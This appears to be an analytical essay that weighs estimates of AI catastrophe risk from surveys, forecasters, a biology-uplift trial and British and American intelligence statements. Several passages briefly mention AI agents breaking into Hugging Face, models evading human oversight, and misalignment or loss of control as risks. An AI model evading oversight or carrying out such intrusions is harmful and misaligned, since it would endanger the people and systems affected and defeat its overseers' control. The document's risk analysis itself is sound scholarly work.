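The upper limit of 53% is not an estimate of the yearly risk. The clean record counts against high estimates but barely affects low ones. Suppose someone in 2022 thought the yearly chance was equally likely to be 30% or 1%. After four quiet years, that person should give the higher figure a probability of only 20%. Someone who started with 1% and 0.1% as equally likely should lower the probability of the higher figure only from 50% to 49%. Anyone who predicted that AI would probably kill large numbers of people by now has reason to reconsider,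 but most serious warnings are about smaller annual risks or about systems that do not exist yet.

The rule also assumes that the trials are alike, but they were not. The chatbots of 2022 could not have run a break-in with hundreds of coordinated agents, so the early years are weak evidence about the systems of 2026. If only the past year is relevant, *n* is 1 and the upper limit is 95%, which excludes almost nothing. Developers have also added safeguards since 2022, which may have lowered the risk.

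Nobody would be left to record human extinction, so people looking back will never find it in their past, whether the risk was large or small. Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens survival as evidence of low risk, but it is a reason to be cautious about treating humanity's survival as proof of safety. The problem is smaller for disasters that kill millions, because most people would survive to record them.

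Engineers who study rare accidents have few disasters to learn from, so they examine the smaller failures that would have to come first. The cases here include a guided rocket that apparently failed its test, an attempt to break into a waterworks that got no further than the login page, and a successful break-in by AI agents. These are not all steps towards the same disaster, and a shooting, whatever a chatbot contributed to it, is not evidence of whether AI could help start an epidemic. But such cases can change a risk estimate quickly. If an AI-assisted intruder reached the controls of a waterworks, that would be stronger evidence of danger than another year without such an incident would be of safety.

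## What experts and forecasters estimate

Four years without an AI catastrophe are too few to calculate a probability from, so researchers have asked people to estimate one. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI ("P(doom)" in slang) at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, who considers it effectively zero. Survey results are less extreme than these individual estimates, but they still differ by large factors, partly because the surveys ask about different events.

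### The MIT and Queensland survey

Saeri and colleagues, at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, published the most widely reported recent figures in June 2026. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025.

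To qualify, an expert needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The researchers emailed people they had identified and asked them to nominate colleagues. These two routes produced 163 completed surveys from 826 invitations. The other hundred or so experts apparently came through professional networks or a public form where people could volunteer. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried about it.

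Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this once assuming that governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. The published figures are the average number of points experts gave to the catastrophic level.

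| Risk | No new measures | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Without new measures, 18 of the 24 risks had an estimated chance of catastrophe of at least 10%. These figures cannot be combined into an overall risk. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%, but if they all depended on the same event, it would be 10%. The risks also overlap. An AI-assisted biological attack would fit both "weapons and cyberattacks", which covers harm that people cause on purpose, and "dangerous capabilities", which covers harm from abilities such as deception or weapons design, whether through misuse, misalignment or accident.

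### Why 21.5% is not a chance of mass death

In the survey, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, a loss of over $100 billion, or intangible harm such as a global loss of privacy. The experts gave one figure for all ten areas of harm, so readers can't work out the chance of more than a million deaths from it.

Some of the results make little sense as forecasts of mass death. Probably few of the experts on false information were imagining a million deaths. Estimates for environmental harm and inequality also stayed above 10% even with pragmatic measures, but the experts' published comments on these risks mention energy use and lost jobs.

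The financial threshold may be easy to reach. Saeri and colleagues first set it at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. One anonymous expert, explaining a rating for discrimination by AI, doubted that pragmatic measures could keep the cost below $20 billion a year. Five years at that rate would total $100 billion, even if no one died.

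An average can also hide deep disagreement. If 80 of 100 experts answered 5% and the other 20 answered 85%, the average would be 21%, although nobody had given a figure near it. The survey's respondents disagreed sharply in this way about how likely catastrophic outcomes were.

Press reports differed in how prominently they gave the definition. Axios led with one-in-five odds that AI would acquire dangerous abilities with weapons or do harm that "could kill millions", and gave the full definition only further down. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gave it in the second sentence. The University of Queensland's press release, *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), also made clear that deaths were only one of several ways to meet the definition.

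### What AI researchers say about extinction

The best-known surveys about extinction come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that first polled AI researchers in 2016. In October 2023 it received answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues, as Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report. Each person answered one of three versions of the main question, chosen at random:

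1. How likely are future AI advances to cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity?
2. How likely is human inability to control advanced AI to cause this?
3. How likely are future AI advances to cause it within 100 years?

The median answers were 5%, 10% and 5%. The second version describes only one way the first could come true, so it cannot be more probable, yet its median was twice as high. Different people answered each version, so the inconsistency is in the group's answers and not necessarily in any one person's. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

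The average for the first version was 16.2%, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high answers. According to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more.

Only about 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives good evidence against this. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median estimate, 5%, as everyone else. Campaigners are therefore unlikely to have produced the result. But the matching medians also suggest that many answers were quick guesses by people who know how to build AI systems but had rarely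 considered whether those systems might end humanity.

The question also combines extinction with disempowerment, which people might survive. AI Impacts says it is unclear how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction, but that there are some signs the share is low. Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* object that asking the question this way favours an alarming view of AI from the start.

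For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in the summer of 2024. They asked, without suggesting a danger, what one thing worried the researchers most about AI. Only 3% named existential risks, and about 11% named malicious use. In the same survey, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

This does not contradict the earlier surveys, which measured something different. A person can think there is a 5% chance of human extinction and still worry more about fraud or unemployment, so the 3% figure is weak evidence of how likely researchers consider extinction. The newer survey also has the lower response rate. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but the 4,260 people whose answers they analysed were only about 4% of those invited.

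### Superforecasters and experts

Experts in a subject are not necessarily good at predicting it, so the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, compares them with "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on short-term questions. Its first large contest ran from June to October 2022, according to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The experts put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, while the superforecasters put it at 1%, the institute's research director says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

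The gap was wider for AI. The contest defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity, now over 800 million people, within five years. The superforecasters gave AI a 0.01% chance of causing one by 2030, and the experts gave it 0.35%, 35 times as much.

The institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger and had them examine each other's arguments. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, who were mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. When the organisers asked about a less extreme event, the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 32% and 1%. The sceptics' estimate was about eight times higher for this event, but the groups still differed by a factor of 32, so they disagreed about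 more than definitions.

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its 339 members as coming from industry, academia and other fields. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of the ninth wave, which ran in May and June 2026. If AI progresses slowly, the median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, so that by 2030 AI can at least match the best humans at both mental and physical work, the estimates are 1% and 10%. In the rapid scenario, experts attribute about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI.

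The panel considered a smaller disaster much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the general public gave 35%. The superforecasters' low estimates of extinction therefore do not come from a general belief that AI is harmless. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and less often from people turning AI into a weapon.

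Both groups also gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened by 2050, would happen by 2031. Multiplying the experts' figures gives a chance of roughly 16% by 2031. Saeri and colleagues obtained a higher figure, 21.5%, for a single type of risk over a similar period, even though their threshold for deaths was 20,000 times as high. Their figure may be higher partly because their survey, unlike the other, counted intangible harm. It also used averages instead of medians and recruited people who specialise in AI risk, which may have raised the figure too.

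### How the question changes the answer

| Source | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable intangible harm, from dangerous capabilities | 2025–2030 | 21.5% (average) |
| Grace and colleagues | Extinction, or permanent and severe disempowerment | No limit | 5% (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Over a tenth of humanity killed | By 2030 | 0.08% or 1%, for slow or rapid progress |
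| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Over a tenth of humanity killed | By 2100 | 2% or 10%, for slow or rapid progress |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By 2050 | 62% (median) |

The time horizon matters when comparing estimates. A 5% chance spread evenly over a century is about 0.05% a year, while a 21.5% chance over five years is nearly 5% a year, almost 100 times as high.

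How respondents are recruited can matter just as much. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, which used a slightly reworded version of Grace and colleagues' question. Before the event, the average answer was 50.5% and the median fell in the band from 40% to 60%. People who choose to attend an event on AI existential risk are not typical, though the change in wording and the gap of over two years between the surveys may also have affected the answers.

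The format of the answer had the most extreme effect. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, people who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median of 5%. When the researchers asked for odds of "1 in X" and gave examples of rare events, such as a lightning strike, the median was 1 in 15 million. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) notes this 750,000-fold difference.

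AI Impacts replies that, to its knowledge, the effect has appeared only once, and that someone who meant one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%. That is a fair defence of its survey. It is also unclear which format better reflects people's beliefs, because examples of very rare events may pull answers down just as a percentage scale may push them up. But a person with a firm estimate would give much the same answer in both formats, so the result suggests that many respondents had no firm estimate and made one up when they saw the question.

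### Forecasts of the Active Site trial

Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, but the Active Site trial of AI help for laboratory beginners provided a rare chance to test forecasts on a related subject. Before the results were known, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted what share of participants would complete the three core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues compare the predictions with the outcome in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

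| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters came closest, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists, who may have forgotten how hard their work is for a beginner. The trial was small, so chance also affected its result. Four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 13%. The superforecasters' estimate of 16% was only slightly above that limit, while the virologists' 40% was far above it.

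The ranking changes if the forecasts are judged on how much AI would help. The superforecasters' medians imply that AI would double the success rate, while the virologists' imply an increase of a third. The virologists were closer to the trial's result on this measure, although they badly overestimated what beginners could do. The trial was too imprecise to rule out either figure.

The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median was 0.3% before they learned the trial's results. Three months later, 65 of them answered again and the median fell to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimate, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged. The 15 most accurate forecasters started lower, at 0.18%, and ended at 0.10%.

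A small change was reasonable because the question covered laboratory accidents and attacks by trained people, and a trial with beginners provides little evidence about either. The forecasters' estimates also moved closer together, which Parry and colleagues interpret as growing consensus. But participants had seen each other's predictions as well as the results, so some may have changed their estimates to match the group's rather than because of the evidence. The same problem can arise in a Delphi survey.

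Superforecasters have done worse than experts at predicting AI progress. According to You On AI's *The 9.7 Percent*, a follow-up to the 2022 contest found that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the scores AI later achieved on four benchmarks, while experts had given 24.6%. Forecasters underestimated how well models would do on tests and overestimated how much models would help in a laboratory. Neither group's record justifies trusting its estimate of extinction risk over the other's.

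Worry about AI does not seem to make people bad at short-term predictions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a group in which three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Their median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate. This is some evidence of good judgement about technology, but a benchmark score a year ahead is much easier to predict than what will happen to humanity.

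### Whether these probabilities should guide policy

The RAND researchers who looked for ways AI could cause human extinction doubt that such probabilities are a sound basis for policy. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers for predictions hides how uncertain and divided they are, and treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future. Readers may mistake a figure such as 21.5% for a measurement, when it is an average of opinions.

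AI Impacts replies that governments cannot avoid guessing, because any decision to speed up or regulate a technology assumes something about how large its benefits and harms will be. The guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) likewise argues that subjective estimates are useful for setting priorities even though nobody can know the objective probability.

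This reply is convincing, but it supports only a rough use of the numbers. AI Impacts itself says the estimates are better treated as a reason for urgent study than as exact figures to act on. How exact a figure needs to be depends on the decision. Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion a year and halve the yearly chance of a catastrophe that would do $10 trillion of damage. The rule is worth its cost if the yearly chance without it is above 0.2%. A government whose advisers gave estimates from 1% to 20% could adopt the rule without deciding who was right. If the estimates ran from 0.01% to 20%, it would have to examine the reasons behind them.

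Saeri and colleagues argue that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, compares AI with nuclear power and aviation in the University of Queensland release, and the frameworks cited in the survey include American guidelines on dam safety. Engineers can estimate a dam's chance of failure from its construction, local floods and the history of similar dams, but the survey's figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies, according to its footnotes. The comparison is a good reason to find out more about AI risk, but it does not show that AI has failed to meet a safety standard that dams meet.

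### What would make a forecast testable

A testable forecast names an event, a deadline and a way to tell whether the event has happened. In the ninth wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, for example, experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, soon after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The institute ruled that this did not count, because Anthropic had already released both models. A less precise question could have left people disagreeing about whether the event had happened.

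By this standard, the MIT and Queensland survey would be hard to score. People could argue for years about whether privacy had been lost globally, or whether AI had caused the loss. Separate questions about deaths, money and political harm would help, since some of the answers could be checked against official statistics. The panel's forecasts of cybercrime are easier to check. The median expert expects losses reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $25 billion in 2026 if AI progresses slowly, and to $31 billion if it progresses rapidly.

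Researchers can then score the forecasts. A common method, the Brier score, is

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The method works well over many questions of moderate probability, because about ten out of every hundred events that someone rates at 10% should occur. It works badly for rare catastrophes. If no catastrophe happens by 2030, a forecaster who said 1% will score 0.0001 and one who said 0.08% will score 0.0000006. Both scores are nearly perfect, although one forecaster thought the danger over 12 times as great.

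A partial solution is to identify earlier events that would change people's estimates of the later one. The Forecasting Research Institute experimented with this approach, which it calls conditional trees, in 2022 and 2023, and applied the same idea in its study of the Active Site trial. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of beginners succeeded with AI and only 5% without it, the forecasters would raise their median estimate of the probability of a major outbreak from 0.3% to 0.7%. They do not expect that result soon. Their median forecast was that 7% of beginners with AI would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

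## What intelligence agencies and governments conclude

Intelligence agencies have taken different public positions on AI as a danger to life. American agencies barely discussed it in their main public report of 2026, while the heads of Britain's domestic and foreign intelligence services have both given speeches warning about it. Superforecasters and AI researchers base their estimates on public evidence. The agencies also have informers, intercepted messages and reports from allied services, so many people assume they know more about the dangers of AI than anyone else.

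### How an intelligence assessment works

An intelligence assessment is a judgement, written for decision-makers, about what an adversary or a danger is likely to do within a certain period. An "all-source" assessment combines every kind of evidence the analysts have. For example, an informer's story about a secret laboratory may be weak evidence by itself but strong evidence when combined with satellite pictures and purchase records.

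Analysts express likelihood in a fixed vocabulary so that readers know roughly what they mean. In April 2026, for example, Britain raised its terrorism threat level to "severe", which means an attack within six months is highly likely, as NDTV's *Iran, Russia, AI, Terrorists* explains. Analysts may also state their confidence, which depends on how good the evidence is. Someone who has examined a coin can be very confident that the chance of heads is 50%, while someone who knows nothing about two football teams might also give each a 50% chance, but with very little confidence.

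The public usually sees intelligence agencies' conclusions without the evidence behind them, and agencies keep some conclusions secret too. Outsiders therefore have to judge an assessment largely by its wording, the agency's past accuracy and whether public evidence supports it.

### The American assessment of March 2026

American law requires the intelligence agencies to report every year on worldwide threats to national security. In the *Annual Threat Assessment* of March 2026, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) lists its top concerns for the American homeland as organised crime, drug trafficking, migration, Islamist terrorism, competition between major powers, and weapons of mass destruction. AI appears under "Technological Challenges", a section that also covers quantum computing and takes up little more than one of the report's 34 pages.

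Much of that page is about competition. The agencies write that China aims to replace the United States as the world leader in AI by 2030, and that advanced chips are therefore a priority for both countries. On the dangers, they write that "it is essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines". They add that AI could help design weapons, influence cyber operations and make uncrewed vehicles more autonomous, and that such uses need careful engineering before wide deployment. They describe no scenario in which AI causes mass death or human extinction.

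The sentence about human control states a requirement rather than a forecast. Elsewhere the agencies routinely say how likely something is, writing that al-Qaeda "probably" has between 15,000 and 28,000 members and that foreign hackers "almost certainly" will continue their attacks. The passage on AI contains no such wording, so it gives no estimate of the chance that people lose control.

The pages on weapons of mass destruction never mention AI. They cover several states' chemical and biological programmes and include a warning that synthetic biology and gene editing could lead to new biological threats. If the agencies had firm evidence that AI was already helping someone build such a weapon, and were willing to publish it, a reader would expect to find it in these pages.

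However, the omission of AI from a chapter is weak evidence that the agencies had no opinion about it. The pages on cyberattacks don't mention AI either, and the agencies clearly thought it mattered there. The director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, presented the assessment to the Senate on 18 March. The statement from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2026) includes the judgement that AI will likely accelerate cyber threats, and gives the example of an extortion campaign in August 2025 in which attackers used an AI tool against targets that included healthcare and emergency services. Gabbard also spoke of "machines that may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people", which is stronger than anything in the written report.

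The agencies looked mainly at the coming year and used information available up to 14 March 2026, before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. They looked further ahead on some subjects, such as missiles, where they expect the number that could strike the United States to grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. The one-year horizon therefore only partly explains why they wrote so little about AI. Another likely reason is that missiles are much easier to count and project than the abilities of future AI models.

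### MI5 on biological weapons and misalignment

Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, raised loss of control in a speech in October 2025, five months before the American report. He said the agencies had to consider autonomous systems "which may evade human oversight and control" (The Independent, *MI5 looking at potential risk from out-of-control AI*, 2025). He said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios" and accepted that AI might never "mean" to cause harm, but he thought it would be reckless to ignore the potential for harm.

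In the next annual speech, on 13 October 2026, McCallum was more specific about misuse. LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail* reports that McCallum gave the greatest weight to the possibility that AI might change the threat from existing or new biological weapons, a danger he called "not yet realised". McCallum said many terrorists have wanted chemical, biological or radiological weapons for at least 25 years but have found them hard to get. AI might give dangerous knowledge to unsophisticated groups if a model's safeguards failed. It might also generate new pathogens.

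The public evidence supports the worry about knowledge better than the worry about unsophisticated groups. In the Active Site trial, beginners with AI were no more likely than beginners without it to complete the core laboratory tasks, although other trials found that AI helped people write better plans. Making and testing a new pathogen would probably require trained scientists, and researchers know much less about how far AI helps people with that training.

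McCallum treated misalignment as a separate risk, "posed by AI itself", and argued that humans have no experience of an actor that can out-think them. He gave no probability. The lack of precedent makes both confident predictions of disaster and confident reassurance harder to justify.

McCallum said MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack. This was the only one of the speech's main claims about AI and terrorism that concerned something MI5 had already seen. None of the press reports describes a particular case, so the public cannot tell whether AI gave them anything the terrorists could not have found with a search engine.

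MI5's spending suggests different priorities from the speech. Rediff's *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (2026) reports that the service now devotes more resources to hostile states than at any time in the Cold War. MI5 could still be taking AI seriously, because an agency has to deal first with the plots it already knows about. MI5 also has specialists who study how Britain's adversaries might operate over the next five years, and McCallum said rapid progress in AI was shrinking those time frames, according to El Balad's *الاستخبارات البريطانية ستؤدي دورًا رئيسيًا في مواجهة تهديدات الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

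McCallum seems to have been blunter in private. Okaz's *الاستخبارات البريطانية*, which relays a report in The Times, describes a cabinet meeting where the heads of Britain's three main intelligence agencies briefed ministers. McCallum told them AI was the most important thing they should be thinking about. One minister compared the moment to the early stages of the Covid-19 pandemic and the 2008 financial crisis, when governments had warnings but did too little. The meeting was part of a roughly annual review of threats, not a response to an imminent danger.

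### The AI Threat Assessment Centre

In the October 2026 speech, McCallum also announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre, based at MI5, which brings in experts from the AI Security Institute, the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre. Its purpose, as quoted in CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*, is to produce assessments that "separate the bluster from the realities".

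This is the third centre of its kind at MI5, after one for terrorism and one for threats from states. UA.News' *MI5 establishes AI threat assessment center in the UK* reports that its staff will rank AI threats and help keep agencies from reaching conflicting assessments. Ministers, not the centre, will decide how to respond. This division is sensible because analysts who also choose the policy may start to favour evidence that supports it.

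The aim of avoiding conflicting assessments is more questionable. Achieving it would help a minister who gets three memos with three different rankings. But when two agencies study a question separately and agree, their agreement is evidence that neither has made an elementary mistake. If they settle their differences before they write, that evidence is lost, and a minister may never learn that the specialists disagreed. The centre could avoid this problem by recording dissenting views in its assessments.

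The public may also find it hard to judge the centre's work. Britain publishes a terrorism threat level with a defined meaning, but reports of the centre's launch mention nothing similar for AI.

### Cyber warnings and the MI6 speech

On 22 June 2026 the heads of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning. They expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months" (Five Eyes cyber security agencies, 2026).

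The five governments addressed the warning to business leaders and did not mention deaths. They advised installing security updates faster, replacing outdated systems, limiting access to important systems and rehearsing for a breach, all of which specialists have recommended for decades. They did not make clear exactly what would happen within months. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* takes them to mean that the hacking abilities of restricted models would become widely available, and notes that they cited no secret sources. Outside experts had been giving much the same warning for months. The statement is therefore good evidence that the five governments accepted the experts' view, but it adds little evidence that the view is correct.

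According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has made the more precise judgement that by 2028 attackers will likely use AI to exploit known weaknesses in old technology, at scale, across critical national infrastructure. People will be able to check this judgement because it specifies an event, a date and a likelihood. It also bears more directly on human life, since critical infrastructure includes hospitals and water supplies, though most attacks on such systems kill nobody.

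Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, gave the strongest recent warning in a speech in Doha on 5 December 2026. Metreweli said that MI6 was tracking "emerging, potentially catastrophic risks", and that AI might speed up access to chemical, biological or autonomous weapons and help people attack infrastructure or break the encryption that protects the economy. CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* reports that Metreweli also said "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help build better ones, was imminent, and called for ways to keep their abilities under human control.

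"Tracking" means that MI6 is looking for evidence of these risks, and "potentially" and "might" leave open how likely they are. "Imminent" is a stronger claim, but Metreweli gave no date and did not say how much self-improvement would count. In November, METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. This suggests that the idea of self-improvement is more than speculation, but it does not show that people are about to lose control.

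Wickham, in *UK MI6 chief urges crisis hotlines to address 'unprecedented' AI danger*, reports that Metreweli also asked developers to open their models to independent testing, give priority to defences against AI, and keep a person at the point of decision. *UK MI6 spy chief warns of AI peril* (2026) adds that Metreweli wanted Western countries to agree with China on crisis hotlines and incident reporting. These precautions would be reasonable even if the chance of catastrophe were small, so they are weak evidence of how likely MI6 thinks a catastrophe is.

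Politicians have gone further than the spy chiefs. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, expressed concern on 2 December that AI could cause human extinction. IBTimes UK's *AI Could Pose 'Catastrophic Risks' to Global Security, MI6 Chief Warns* (2026) notes that Metreweli made no such prediction. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has warned that AI may develop beyond human control, and hopes to secure an international agreement at a G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027.

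### RAND's study for the Department of Homeland Security

In 2022 the US Congress also ordered an assessment of the risks that could set back civilisation or end humanity over the next 30 years. The Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency commissioned RAND to carry it out. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) compared AI with asteroids, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. Its findings are not official government opinion.

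They concluded that AI makes existing catastrophic risks worse, including those from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They also thought it could destabilise governments, economies and infrastructure, and might disempower humanity. They called the likelihood of a catastrophe "deeply uncertain" because it depends heavily on what people decide to do, and they found little evidence or rigorous modelling to estimate it from.

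Willis and colleagues used the geological record to put the yearly chance of a supervolcanic eruption at about 1 in 15,000, or roughly 1 in 500 over 30 years. They gave no figure for AI and could not say with any confidence how much the risk was changing. The missing figure does not mean the risk is low, and their options for reducing it include pausing AI development until safety protocols exist. They offered no plan for recovering from an AI catastrophe because nobody could say what form it would take.

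The study is now two years old, and some of the evidence it lacked has since appeared, notably the controlled trials in biology. Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon contributed to both this study and RAND's later work on extinction, so any agreement between the two is partly due to shared authorship.

| Source | Period | Main concerns about AI | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 30 years | Worsening of existing dangers, disempowerment | "Deeply uncertain" |
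| American agencies, March 2026 | Mainly the next year | Competition with China, human control of machines | None given |
| Five Eyes cyber agencies, June 2026 | "Months" | Faster and larger cyberattacks | "Anticipated" |
| MI5, October 2026 | None given | Biological weapons, misalignment | None given |
| National Cyber Security Centre | By 2028 | Attacks on old infrastructure systems | "Likely" |
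| MI6, December 2026 | None given | Weapons, infrastructure, encryption, loss of control | None given |

### Whether official silence refutes the alarm

The American journalist Klippenstein (2026), in *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?*, argues that the public should trust the spy agencies over AI companies and their critics, because both of those have money at stake. Klippenstein quotes three sentences from the *Annual Threat Assessment*, calls them the "sum total" of what the agencies have to say about the dangers of AI, and notes that they mention no extinction, superintelligence or machine uprising. On this view AI simply magnifies threats that already exist. Klippenstein's argument can be set out as follows:

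1. If AI threatened to kill people on a vast scale, the American agencies would say so in their annual assessment.
2. They do not say so.
3. So AI probably does not threaten to kill people on a vast scale.

The second premise is true, although the three sentences leave out what the agencies wrote about weapons design and cyber operations. The first premise is much weaker. It depends on what the agencies have to look for, how far ahead they look and when they wrote.

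Intelligence agencies mainly watch foreign governments, terrorists and criminals. A misaligned model inside a Californian company would involve none of these, so its developer and outside testers such as METR are much more likely to notice the problem than a spy agency is. The agencies' silence is therefore weak evidence about loss of control. It is stronger evidence about misuse, because they are supposed to find terrorist groups with biological weapons programmes. Their pages on such weapons do not mention AI, which is some evidence that, in March 2026, they knew of no advanced plot involving AI that they were willing to make public.

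The period an assessment covers matters because small yearly risks add up. A 1% yearly chance of catastrophe comes to about 26% over the 30 years of RAND's study. But an assessment of the next 12 months could reasonably cover drug gangs instead, since synthetic opioids alone killed more than 38,000 Americans in a year.

The age of the sources further weakens Klippenstein's argument. Klippenstein wrote in September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face attack, but relied on an assessment from March. The document Klippenstein cites as the Department of Homeland Security's most recent threat assessment dates from September 2024. Even that document includes the spread of chemical and biological knowledge among the problems AI makes worse.

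AI can add substantial danger even if it "simply magnifies" existing threats. If the yearly chance of a deliberately caused pandemic were 1 in 1,000 without AI and 3 in 1,000 with it, AI would account for two-thirds of the danger without creating a new kind of threat. Klippenstein also cites RAND's description of AI as "adding entropy and chaos to already-wicked problems". This fairly summarizes one of RAND's conclusions, but Willis and colleagues also listed human disempowerment, and their chart of risks shows "unaligned artificial general intelligence" separately from AI's effects on existing risks.

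Klippenstein has a stronger case in objecting to people who present extinction as something the authorities expect. No agency named here has forecast it. The *Annual Threat Assessment* uses the phrase "existential threat to the Homeland", but about a wider war involving Russia, so the report does not avoid such language altogether.

### Whether official warnings confirm the danger

Other people infer the opposite, that AI must be very dangerous if the heads of MI5 and MI6 are worried. Their concern carries some weight because they see secret reports, and MI5's McCallum has spent 30 years judging which threats are credible. He also doesn't describe every threat as grave. When asked about Russian trolling around the Brexit referendum, he called it comparatively unimpressive.

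But agencies have reasons to warn even when a danger is unlikely. The public will blame them for an attack they failed to foresee but soon forget a warning that came to nothing. If an agency expects a missed attack to harm it 50 times as much as a false alarm, it has reason to warn whenever it puts the chance of an attack above about 2%. So even an honest warning doesn't mean that an attack is probable. A new threat can also justify new staff and powers, and McCallum announced the new centre in the same speech as the warning about biological weapons.

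Past mistakes are another reason for caution. In 2002 American and British agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but inspectors found no stockpiles after the 2003 invasion. That error is especially relevant because it also concerned weapons of mass destruction and secret evidence that the public could not check. *Spook season with McCallum*, a comment on the 2024 MI5 speech in the left-wing British newspaper Morning Star, accuses the security services of a history of publicising bogus evidence for political reasons. The piece is openly partisan. The Iraq error shows that several agencies can agree and still be mistaken, though it does not show that a new judgement about AI is wrong.

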